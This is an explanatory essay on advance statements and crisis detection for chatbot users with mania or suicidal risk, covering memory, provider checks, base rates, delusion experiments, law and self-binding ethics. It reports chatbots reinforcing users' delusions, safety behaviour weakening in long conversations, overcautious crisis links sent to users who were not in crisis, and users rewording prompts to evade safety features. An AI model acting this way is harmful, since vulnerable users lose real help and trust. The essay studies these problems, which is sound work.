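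An advance statement that exists only in a conversation is the weakest kind. It may not carry over to the next chat, and it can disappear from the current one. When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the system keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice. Someone who writes hundreds of messages a night could unintentionally cause her own warning to be dropped.

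She may not know how weak her rule is, either. If she types it into a chat and ChatGPT promises to hold her to it, she may not look for anything stronger. OpenAI has at least tried to prevent such promises. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Cornelißen reports that the current version forbids the model to claim that it has saved something when it doesn't know whether it has. The honest reply would be that ChatGPT will remind her of the rule but that she can cancel it at any time.

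Chatbots carry saved memory and custom instructions over from one conversation to the next, so these can stay in effect for a very long time. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (2026), Illingworth recalls telling an AI research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. His field then moved on to preprints and reports from AI companies, and for months the tool left these out without any error message. He found the rule only when he read the file containing it.

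His story is encouraging for someone who wants an instruction to last, but it also shows the danger of never reviewing one. A woman who changes her medication or her working hours may need different rules, and she won't notice that the old ones are wrong until they get in her way. A yearly reminder to reread the statement would help. It could come by email in the daytime, when she is more likely to be well.

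Memory doesn't solve the problem of rank, though. Under the current rules, a preference that the model has inferred from earlier chats never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. If ChatGPT has only inferred that she avoids working late, it should follow her request for a pitch. If it has saved her rule word for word, the rule is presumably still a user's instruction, so her later request would override it. She can also delete the saved rule.

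Memory also raises a privacy problem. A useful statement contains some of the most sensitive facts about a person, and this woman uses her assistant for work. OpenAI's rules address this with an example that Cornelißen describes. A user once told the model that she was pregnant, and it mustn't reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. A list of past delusions would need the same care, and the woman would have to trust the model to take it every time. It would be safer to keep the statement apart from ordinary memory and show it to the model only when one of her signs appeared.

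The strongest place for her statement is an account setting that she can switch on at once but cancel only after a delay. The provider could enforce it with software outside the model that blocks the account at certain hours, as Quiet Hours do for teenagers. She couldn't argue her way past the block, but it would also shut her out if she needed help on a bad night. Alternatively, the provider could pass her statement to the model as a system or developer instruction, so that it refused to help with the investor pitch but still answered a question about chest pain. But the model would then have to recognise a business plan even if she called it a short story.

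| Where the statement is | How long it lasts | How she can cancel it | What else can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Until the chat ends or grows too long | With one message | A new chat may not contain it |
| Saved memory or custom instructions | Until somebody edits it | With one message, or by deleting it | It goes out of date, or turns up in the wrong place |
| Account setting with a delayed exit | Until she cancels it and the delay has passed | By asking, then waiting | She opens another account or product |

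The delay before a cancellation takes effect has to outlast the episode. If she asks to cancel on the third day of a three-week mania, a seven-day wait protects her until the tenth day, which leaves eleven days without the rule. A thirty-day wait would cover the whole episode. A month seemed too long for a phone limit, because she would also have to wait when she had a good reason to cancel. Here she would lose only help with business ideas after midnight, and most people can live with that for a month even if they have changed their minds for good reasons.

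A provider could shorten the wait when the signs she listed herself are absent. Her cancellation would take effect the next day if she had used the assistant at normal hours for the past two weeks, but would take thirty days if she had been writing to it all night since Sunday. The provider already has the times of her messages, so she wouldn't have to report anything, and a calm woman who no longer wanted the rule would hardly notice the delay. The night-shift worker would still have trouble, since her hours look much like those of someone who is manic. She could ask somebody she had named in advance, such as her sister, to confirm that she had a new job.

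People can already build a rough version without the provider's help. ChatGPT lets people create customised versions of the chatbot, and the person who creates one acts as a developer. The woman's sister could create one that contained the statement and keep control of it. The statement would outrank anything the woman typed. But the woman could still use the ordinary ChatGPT, which would not contain the statement. Her sister's version would work only for as long as she chose to open it, so she would be in roughly the same position as before.

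Stricter rules might also put people off. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which users felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot's safety features cut in, especially if they couldn't see why one topic was allowed and another wasn't. Some then wrote prompts to get round the restrictions. Pendse and colleagues want the chatbot to explain its limits clearly when someone first raises mental health, before they run into them. If the user had written an advance statement, the chatbot could also explain a refusal by pointing to it. That might help someone who is a little unwell and still recognises her own reasons. But a woman who is manic may be angrier at a refusal that quotes her own words than at one from OpenAI, and because she wrote the statement, she knows which words to avoid.

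## Checks that the provider runs without asking the user

OpenAI looks for signs of a crisis in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, even if the user never wrote a statement or named a contact. According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it passes sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Nobody has to enrol in this check, and a manic user can escape it only by going to another product. But the provider has to find a small number of people in crisis, most of whom have told it nothing about their past, among hundreds of millions of users.

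### What a provider can see

The clearest signal of suicide risk is what a person writes. She may say that she wants to die, or give a less direct sign that clinicians listen for, such as calling herself a burden on others. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe both kinds in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, and point out that some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear that someone will send the police or put them in hospital.

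A user's words can mislead a detector because people write about things that aren't happening to them. When Anthropic studied conversations with its chatbot Claude in April 2025, it excluded requests for written content because they made up a large share of its first validation sample. A live detector can't exclude them this way. Given a novelist's chapter about a suicidal soldier, it has to distinguish the character from the user. Religious language is also hard to judge. A woman who writes that God spoke to her may be describing a prayer that everyone in her church would recognise, or she may be becoming psychotic.

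A provider can also compare a person's current use with her past use. Sending 400 messages in one night is more worrying from someone who usually sends 20 during office hours than from someone who does it every week. British gambling companies already have to look for changes of this kind. The comparison requires a history, so it doesn't work for a new user or for someone who spreads her conversations over three chatbots.

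A provider can check how long and at what hour someone uses a chatbot without any history of that user. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, recommend that providers detect very intensive use and respond by suggesting a break or sleep. They stress that heavy use could contribute to illness or result from illness that is already developing. It is a warning sign in either case, so the direction of cause hardly matters for detection. But these checks can't distinguish a nurse who works nights from an entrepreneur in a manic episode, or a depressed person who has stopped writing from someone on holiday.

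Some crises become visible only over a whole conversation, or over several. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man with no psychiatric diagnosis who began by using ChatGPT for his son's assignment and, over three weeks, became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking formula. Many of his messages presumably looked like enthusiasm for mathematics. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes someone who says he can drive around the clock because two nights without sleep have shown him that he is invincible. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might mistake this for play and reinforce it by asking curious questions.

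In May 2026 OpenAI began to connect such signs across conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on what a user said earlier, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not mania or psychosis, so no summary would record the sleepless week of the woman with the investor pitch.

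Reports from other people are the only signal from outside the chats. Anthropic has procedures for cases that users or third parties bring to it. A sister may know that a user has stopped eating or given away her furniture, but a vindictive former husband could also send a report, and the company can't easily check either story.

| Signal | Harmless explanations | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|
| What the user writes | Fiction, prayer, jokes | People who hide how they feel |
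| Change from her usual pattern | A new job, a baby, a deadline | New users, users of several chatbots |
| Length and hour of use | Night work, travel | People who go quiet |
| Course of a conversation | A long novel or game | People who change accounts |
| Reports from others | A family quarrel, malice | People who live alone |

The provider can read the first four without the user's cooperation, but it usually can't read her history. Saltz and Leibowicz write that past suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable signs of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to them. A user who writes an advance statement supplies this history.

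### How common the signs are

Shah and Morrin took their figure of 0.07 per cent for psychosis or mania from estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) also estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or 1.2 million people out of about 800 million. The shares of messages were smaller, at 0.01 per cent for psychosis or mania and 0.05 per cent for explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

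OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change materially, because small differences in method have a large effect when counting something so rare. The estimates also rely on signs in text, so the 0.15 per cent leaves out users who never mention their plans and may include some who are writing fiction.

A newer figure comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where researchers searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for mentions of AI. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, reports that the researchers judged chatbot use to have worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent. In 18 of these cases the chatbot had amplified distorted ideas that the patient already had, and in three it seemed to have set off such ideas. OpenAI's figure includes everyone with possible signs, whatever the cause, so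 the two figures don't contradict each other. The Vanderbilt figure is probably too low, because the search would miss cases where the clinician never asked about chatbots.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that these patients may be the most vulnerable. Among 17 other patients who used chatbots in everyday ways, about 18 per cent were in a first episode. The numbers are small and come from one medical centre. But people in a first episode, like the man in Shah and Morrin's case report, have no warning signs to put in a statement. Any protection inside the chatbot for the 17 first-episode patients therefore had to come from a check they had not chosen.

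### Why most alarms are false

The detector imagined for mania, which caught 90 per cent of the people who were ill and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, would also raise mostly false alarms if it looked for explicit signs of suicidal planning. In the language of medical testing, it has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. Both figures are assumptions, and generous ones. The share of its flags that are right is

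(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of people who really show the signs. Among a million users with a prevalence of 0.15 per cent, the detector flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so about 12 per cent of its flags are right. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its estimates, where it compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

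As with mania, its flags are right much more often among people who enrolled in a check because of past episodes. If 5 per cent of 1,000 such people are in crisis, it flags 45 of those 50 and wrongly flags nine or ten others, so about 83 per cent of its flags are right.

Knowing that a person has enrolled raises their odds 35-fold, from about 1:666 to 1:19, before the detector reads anything. To reach 83 per cent without that knowledge, the provider would have to cut false alarms from one person in 100 to about one in 3,500. Fiction and religious language alone would probably cause more false alarms than that.

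This evidence remains even if the check fails. When the woman cancels her midnight rule at three in the morning, she loses its protection, but the provider still knows that she once expected to become manic and described how it would begin. The provider can also treat the hour at which she cancelled the rule as evidence.

Enrolment does much less to protect the whole population. If 2,000 of a million users enrol and 5 per cent of them are in crisis, enrolment covers only 100 of the 1,500 users in crisis. A perfect check for enrolled users would still miss the other 1,400. A provider could persuade more people to enrol by asking everyone when they open an account, but enrolment would then be weaker evidence that any one of them is in crisis. If all million enrolled, the proportion of enrolled users in crisis would be 0.15 per cent, the same as in the whole population. The provider would therefore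 need to ask people why they enrolled and give more weight to those who report past episodes.

Adding a second signal also helps. Suppose a sudden rise in night-time use occurs in 60 per cent of people in crisis and 5 per cent of everyone else, independently of what they write. If the provider acts only when both signals are present, it flags 810 people correctly and about 500 wrongly, so 62 per cent of its flags are right, but it now misses almost half of those in crisis. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a novelist who writes about suicide may also work at night.

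False alarms also accumulate over time. If the errors are independent, a person with no signs who faces a 1 per cent chance of a false flag every week has a 41 per cent chance of at least one in a year. The errors probably aren't independent, so the detector would more likely flag the novelist repeatedly and most people not at all.

Human reviewers can catch some of these errors, as they do before OpenAI notifies a trusted contact, but they can't check every flag. With 800 million users, the hypothetical detector would produce about nine million flags a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 19,000 people working full-time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

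Even a correct flag only means that the person shows signs of suicide risk. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

### Safeguards in long conversations

A provider's check doesn't depend on the user's consent, but it can still weaken when she needs it. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its own rules many messages later. In other cases, the system that should have blocked a reply had rated the conversation as less serious than it was.

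People who aren't in a crisis also write for hours, but someone who can't sleep and has stopped talking to her family is especially likely to. The failures therefore happen in the conversations where they do the most damage. A test on typical conversations, which are short, would detect few of them.

OpenAI has since worked on the problem. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty. Seven months later it reported that a further update had improved safe responses by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm where the risk emerged gradually. It didn't give the starting rate, but a rate that rose by half can't have started above 67 per cent, or above 50 if OpenAI meant percentage points. So before the update, ChatGPT must have given an unsafe response in at least a third of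 these tests.

Both figures can be true because the tests differed. OpenAI had also picked the second set to be hard, so the failure rate on that set is a poor guide to everyday use. Still, anyone who read only the first figure in late 2025 would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

### Experiments on escalating delusions

Researchers have tested how chatbots respond when a user's beliefs become steadily stranger. Most use scripted or simulated users, because it would be unethical to leave a person with psychosis alone with a chatbot to see what happens. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), an article on the news site Futurism, reports on an analysis of real chats, which also found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional beliefs.

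*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripts of 12 messages each. In each script, the user starts out lonely or curious, develops a delusion, and then asks for help in acting on it. The user states the belief openly in half of the scripts and hides it behind plausible requests in the rest. The models urged the user to seek help in 37 per cent of the turns where that would have been appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did. They did worse when the delusion was hidden. They also intervened less when the danger was financial ruin or isolation than when it was self-harm, so they may be less likely to intervene when a manic woman's business plan could ruin her.

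Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, replaced the script with a second AI model. It played a user prone to depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, and tried to draw harmful replies from nine chatbots over up to ten turns. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Across 810 conversations, the scores were highest for psychosis and mania. Scores rose as the conversations went on, fastest for those two conditions.

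The simulated user was looking for weaknesses and may have pushed harder each turn, so length may not be the only reason for the rise. Weilnhammer and colleagues also accessed the models directly rather than through the companies' apps, which may add safeguards. To test one remedy, they took conversations that had gone wrong, replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, and let the conversations continue. The chatbot's later replies were safer for at least five turns, but only by about 0.4 points on average. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

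Ten turns take less than an hour, but a psychosis can develop over weeks, so Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. On the first day the user is tired and stressed by remote work, and he wonders whether companies track his data. On the third he has slept badly and keeps thinking about being watched through his devices. By the tenth he asks whether someone is targeting people like him to change their thoughts. Later he begins to suspect that his friends, colleagues and family are under the same influence. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated this as a possible mental health problem. The researchers also recorded when a model advised the user to talk to it less or stop.

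| Models | First treated it as a possible mental health problem | Days with advice to step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Days 3 to 6 | 23 to 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | None |
| Six others, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | None |

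The four models in the last row responded to the user's decline by offering more emotional support as the month went on, but they kept treating the beliefs as a reasonable topic. A detector that counted sympathetic phrases would have rated them well.

The GPT-5.1 models show that a check can be triggered and still not be enforced. By the third or fourth week they consistently recognised the problem, but they continued to present themselves as the user's helper. Sterna and colleagues consider this risky because the user's suspicions were about technology and he had come to trust the chatbot as an ally. The lack of advice to step away is a firmer finding than the ratings of how supportive the replies were, on which the student raters agreed poorly.

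The earliest response is not necessarily the best. Claude Haiku 4.5 told the user to step away on the third day, when he had reported one bad night and a worry that many healthy people share. Sterna and colleagues call this premature because the model could first have explained how advertising works and helped him test his fears. Most people who send such a message need only that kind of explanation and help.

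Sterna and colleagues ran each model only once, and the user's next message did not depend on the model's reply. A real person might have calmed down on day four after a good answer, or got worse after a bad one. The companies have also released newer models since those runs in November and December 2025.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the eight models that Au Yeung and colleagues tested, with a safety intervention in about 4.6 of 6 turns, yet it never recognised the problem in the 30 days of Sterna's experiment. The type of delusion may explain the difference. The models in Au Yeung's study intervened least, in 0.7 of 6 turns on average, when the user found hidden messages and connections in ordinary events, which is how the beliefs in Sterna's script begin. A provider that tested its model only on users who think they are the messiah could easily miss this weakness.

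### When the intervention does harm

An intervention can hurt the person it is meant to protect. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, describe a user of the Chinese platform RedNote who had felt complete empathy from a chatbot while writing about trauma and self-harm, then felt rejected and helpless when an automated safety warning interrupted. Ni and Yang argue that such a break can cause shame and make people less willing to seek help again. They compare it to a therapist dropping a patient without warning, which professional ethics forbids.

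Their paper is a viewpoint without new data, and nobody knows how often this happens or how long the distress lasts. But Saltz and Leibowicz share the concern, writing that a system that ends the conversation and displays a hotline number may be abandoning someone in a crisis. They add that the number alone is not a safety plan, which clinicians and patients write together.

False alarms cause a different kind of harm. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), an analysis of Reddit posts, quotes a user who said ChatGPT repeatedly sent them links to a mental health crisis line while they were trying to correct its mistakes. This is one anonymous account, but with the detector described above, about seven out of eight people who received such a link would not be in crisis. Some of them would learn to ignore it, as phone users learn to close pop-ups.

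Other users learn to avoid the check. Some of the people Pendse and colleagues interviewed had reworded their requests after a safety feature cut in. A person who discovers that certain words end the conversation may stop using them and go on talking about everything else. She then gets neither the help nor the warning, and the provider's detector becomes worse at recognising the people who most dislike being interrupted.

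Ni and Yang suggest a gentler sequence, in which the chatbot explains its safety rules before anything sensitive comes up. If a rule later applies, it acknowledges the user's feelings, says in plain language what it can't discuss, and offers a few choices, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. They have not tested this. The approach would probably help someone in despair who still wants company, but a warm and patient chatbot could also keep a deluded user talking all night, as the GPT-5.1 models might have done.

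Clinicians don't always agree on the right response either. When OpenAI had experts judge whether replies in serious mental health conversations were acceptable, the experts agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Clinicians who rated the same exchange for Weilnhammer and colleagues agreed with one another slightly less than with the automated judge.

### What the law requires

Two American states have made some of these checks compulsory for companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026. Both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. New York's law explicitly requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

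Both laws also require reminders. In New York, the operator must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California requires the three-hour reminder only for users the operator knows are minors, and that reminder must also suggest a break.

A reminder every three hours is a weak check for someone who is manic. She already knows that she is talking to a machine, and by the third hour she may have sent a hundred messages. If an operator treated each new chat as a separate interaction and restarted the clock, she could miss the reminders, as she could miss ChatGPT's own suggestions to take a break. The duty to detect a crisis doesn't help her either, because it concerns suicide and self-harm. An assistant that she uses for work also may not count as a companion.

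From July 2027, California will require operators to report every year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This will give the public a figure companies have seldom published. But an operator could raise the figure by showing a hotline number to anyone who mentions a bad day, and the law doesn't require them to report how many of the users referred were in crisis or how many other users in crisis the system missed.

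## When a check may override what the user now says

A woman may tell her AI assistant not to help with business ideas after midnight, then months later tell it to forget that rule. Even if the provider is almost certain that she is manic, it may not know which instruction to follow. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he often asks his graduate students, "how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?" Ulysses gave his crew their orders on the same voyage, and they met the danger where he had told them to expect it, but an assistant may hold a three-year-old rule from someone whose life has since changed.

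### The case for the earlier self

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of the earlier self. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) asked why anyone should respect a choice that harms the person who makes it. His answer was that autonomy lets people shape their whole lives by their own values, whether they do it well or badly. He rejected the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people do what they themselves think is bad for them, as many smokers do.

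Dworkin argues that a decision can keep its authority after the person who made it has lost the ability to run their life. He calls this precedent autonomy. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing, on religious grounds, and asked others to hold him to it. After an accident he needs blood and begs for it. If he simply finds that he wants to live, doctors should give it to him, because he is still in charge of his life and has changed his mind. If the accident has deranged him, and he will be appalled when he recovers, they should withhold it. He would regret the transfusion in both cases, so the right response depends on whether he could still direct his life when he asked for blood, not on whether he would regret it later.

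Dworkin limits this to actual decisions about the situation that has arisen. If relatives say that a man loved sport and so would not want to live in a wheelchair, they are only guessing what he would have chosen. The woman's written rule therefore has a claim to be followed that an assistant's prediction of what she would choose would not have.

Dworkin also has in mind a broader ability than the one doctors assess for a single treatment, namely the ability to fit decisions into a life with some coherent character. A manic woman who can explain every line of her business plan might pass the narrow test and fail the broad one. But the broad test is easier to abuse, since a religious convert or a wife who leaves after thirty years may also break with everything they used to value.

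Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, also argued that people gain a great deal from the freedom to bind themselves to others by contract, yet the law gives them almost no way to make a binding promise to themselves. A man can check into a weight-loss clinic, but he can't authorise it to keep him when he asks to leave. Schelling saw this as a gap in the law but didn't recommend simply filling it, because he feared that employers, judges and spouses would start to demand such promises, and that the wrong side of a person might make a binding promise first.

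### The case for the present self

Dworkin later built his argument around Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had met. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and the student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. If Margo had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment should she become demented, Dworkin would follow it. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) replied that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death while the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life.

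In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) cites research showing that people often overestimate how much an illness or injury would reduce their well-being, because they don't foresee how far they would adapt. Someone who signs a directive may therefore be refusing a life that would be better than she expects. Her concerns may also change so much that the values behind the directive no longer matter to her. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes Dworkin's premise that people with dementia have lost the capacity for autonomy. If Margo still values her painting, what she wants now may deserve respect, even if she can't plan a life around it.

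The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised a more basic doubt in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He held that psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, are what matters over time, rather than identity, and that these connections can be strong or weak. In one of his examples, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as someone else.

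In middle age he does ask. Perhaps his wife must refuse, because only the young man could release her from the promise, and he no longer exists. Or perhaps the young man had no more right to give away the older man's land than to give away a stranger's. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* applies the second idea to dementia, arguing that a patient's directive loses authority if she is only weakly connected to the person who signed it.

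People who favour self-binding sometimes undermine their own case. *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions* (Gergel, 2022) quotes a person with bipolar disorder who wrote that when ill "you can become another person". The writer meant this as a reason to follow the well self, but taken literally it would be a reason not to follow it, since nobody can consent to treatment on behalf of a stranger. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) accepts that precedent autonomy requires both continuity and a break between the well self and the ill self. When the paper's patient P is manic, he gives away his possessions but still knows who he is and remembers his life.

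Parfit's view also gives a reason to side with the well self. If a woman's manic and well selves are nearly separate people, her manic spending spree is rather like spending somebody else's money, and even Mill allowed interference to prevent harm to others.

The disability-rights objection rests on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. According to Gergel and colleagues, the committee that monitors the convention rejects the concept of impaired decision-making capacity and wants states to abolish involuntary treatment. On this view, people may need help to decide, such as more time or a trusted companion, but nobody should decide for them. The objection has some force because people with and without a diagnosis make reckless decisions, but those with one are more likely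 to be overruled.

The committee's 2014 commentary on Article 12 describes advance planning as a form of support and says that the person, not somebody assessing her capacity, should decide when a directive takes effect. That comes close to letting the woman list her own signs of mania. But she can still state her wishes clearly at three in the morning, and the committee was thinking of people who can't communicate theirs.

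Gergel and Owen reply that the committee confuses a person's standing as a holder of rights, which never lapses, with her ability to make a particular decision, which can lapse. They see a directive as a way for a person to use her rights, not lose them. Gergel and colleagues add that most people with bipolar disorder in their survey supported the idea. That is a good reason to offer directives, but it doesn't answer the minority who object, because a majority can't waive other people's rights.

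### Elster's second thoughts

The social theorist Jon Elster did much to make self-binding a subject for philosophers with *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In it he suggested that voters use periodic elections to bind themselves against their own impulses. Critics objected that constitutions mostly let one generation bind the next, and by the time of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster agreed that he had been mistaken. He argued that no group in a society can claim to speak for the whole, whereas a person does have a part that plans for the rest, so he kept the idea of self-binding for individuals. But if Parfit is right, this difference is a matter of degree. The more a user has changed since she wrote her rule, the more she resembles a citizen under a constitution she never voted for.

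Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, examines the traditional claim that people precommit in a cold state to prevent decisions in a hot one. Real cases don't always fit this claim. Many gamblers exclude themselves in the shock of a big loss, and Jessica, the patient in the British case report, was depressed when she first met her doctors about her document. A rule shouldn't override what the user says now just because it was made earlier.

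Elster had also proposed a test for finding the authentic self. As Schelling reports it, one self usually plans ahead to restrain the other, which cares only about the present episode, and this is a reason to side with the planner. The test would favor the calm self that set the midnight rule, but it would also favor the self of a woman with anorexia that plans for weeks to defeat her own hunger.

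### When the earlier self comes back

Dworkin and Dresser were arguing about dementia, where the person who signed the directive will not recover to say whether others did the right thing. Dresser's case for setting the directive aside is most convincing there. The signer had never had dementia and had to guess what it would be like. Nobody will be disappointed later if doctors ignore the document, and the patient cannot return to their earlier life.

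People with bipolar disorder do recover from their episodes. P, who is 48, has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one manic episode, people took his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. He wants doctors to admit him by force as soon as an episode starts, even if he still seems to have some control. He has been in both states many times, so he knows what each is like. In a study that Gergel and Owen cite, 97 per cent of patients admitted with mania had impaired capacity, which patients often regain in about a month. Others would therefore overrule him for weeks rather than for the rest of his life. Gergel and Owen conclude that bipolar disorder is unusually well suited to precedent autonomy, and P's history supports this.

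A person who recovers can also judge what others did, although their gratitude is weaker evidence than it seems. Schelling recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab begs them to stop. Schelling at first thought that he would have thanked them in Ahab's place, and that this settled the matter. Then he noticed that the man who gives thanks is no longer in pain. He asks whether that man, if he learned that his other leg was infected and needed the same treatment, would take back his thanks in case they burned him again.

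Asking someone whether he wants the same thing next time is therefore a better test than asking whether he is grateful. P passes this test, since he hates compulsory detention and has repeated his request for three years.

Not everyone recovers so fully. A man who is depressed for ten months of the year spends little time as the self his friends call real, and they may be choosing the version they like best. Schelling thinks it may be a mistake to look for an authentic self in such cases, because both selves can be authentic. He describes someone who pleads at night to die and is relieved at midday that nobody took the plea seriously. He doesn't claim to know which self to believe. But she can reconsider only if she lives through the night, and that is a strong reason to protect her for now.

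### Three requests to cancel

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a way to decide without choosing between selves. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he distinguished hard paternalism, which overrides someone's voluntary choice for their own good, from soft paternalism, which allows others to interfere only when the choice is not substantially voluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. In Mill's classic example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may pull him back, because he wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, the passer-by should let him.

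Three people each ask an assistant, at one in the morning, to drop a rule that they wrote for themselves. One is a translator who used to work through the night and told the assistant to refuse her help after midnight. Now she has clients in Tokyo, starts work in the afternoon and sleeps until nine. She knows what she is doing, so holding her to the rule would be hard paternalism. Kopeikin notes that the philosopher Radden counts changing one's mind, like binding oneself, as an expression of autonomy. Schaab argues in *Binding Oneself* that people's duties to themselves are owed only to their present self, who can waive them. If so, the translator owes nothing to her past self, and the assistant should drop the rule.

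The second is a gambler who told the assistant never to help him with bets. A match starts in an hour and he craves a bet, though he still believes he will lose and regret it. Dworkin warns against confusing such a man with someone who has lost the capacity to run his life, because giving in to temptation can be an exercise of autonomy. Feinberg's test gives no clear answer either, since a strong craving makes a choice less voluntary without making it involuntary.

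The better argument for refusing him is that he asked for the refusal, the match will soon be over, and the assistant is only declining to help. A friend who won't drive him to the casino isn't restraining him. This argument would justify a refusal for one evening, but not a message to his employer or a block on his bank account.

The third person, the manic woman, has lost insight. She believes she is well, so like the man at the bridge, she is missing a fact on which her choice depends. Gergel and Owen think this sets mania apart from weakness of will, and they call comparisons with Christmas savings accounts misleading. A saver who is tempted to spend the money can feel the conflict and may talk himself out of spending it. P says that during a mania "you don't know the difference" between being well and being ill. Soft paternalism fits the manic woman's case best, but she and the translator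 may type the same sentence.

### Why disagreement is not proof

The wording of a request to cancel doesn't show whether it is a symptom. In *Architectural Wisdom*, a proposal for governing AI systems, Chang (2026) comes close to treating every such request as one. Chang argues that a system should be open to revision, but need not honour a request from someone whom the situation has predictably "captured", as the Sirens captured Odysseus. That is reasonable, but it leaves open who decides that a person is captured, and on what evidence.

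If her request to cancel the rule is itself taken as evidence that she is ill, the rule stays in force whether or not she agrees with it. Nobody could ever cancel such a rule or discover that it was a bad one.

Gergel and Owen describe a real directive that came close to this, made in the Netherlands under the previous law for a woman with bipolar disorder. It authorised six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment if two of eight signs appeared. The signs included buying presents, inviting people to dinner and a "basic rejecting attitude". If she bought her niece a birthday present and then refused to see her doctor, she might have met the test. Gergel and Owen object that such signs overlap with ordinary behaviour. In their own scheme, the signs lead to an offer of treatment and, if the person refuses, an assessment of her capacity, but they don't prove that she has lost capacity.

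Disagreement can still carry some information. Suppose 1,000 people have written a rule like the woman's, and 100 of them are manic in a given month. Ninety of those 100 ask to cancel their rule, and so do 45 of the 900 who are well. Two-thirds of the requests (90 of 135) then come from people who are manic. Three years later, many of the rules are out of date, and 270 of the 900 well people ask to cancel. Now only a quarter of the requests (90 of 360) come from manic people. Each request looks the same as before, so a provider that recorded every one as a symptom would not notice the change.

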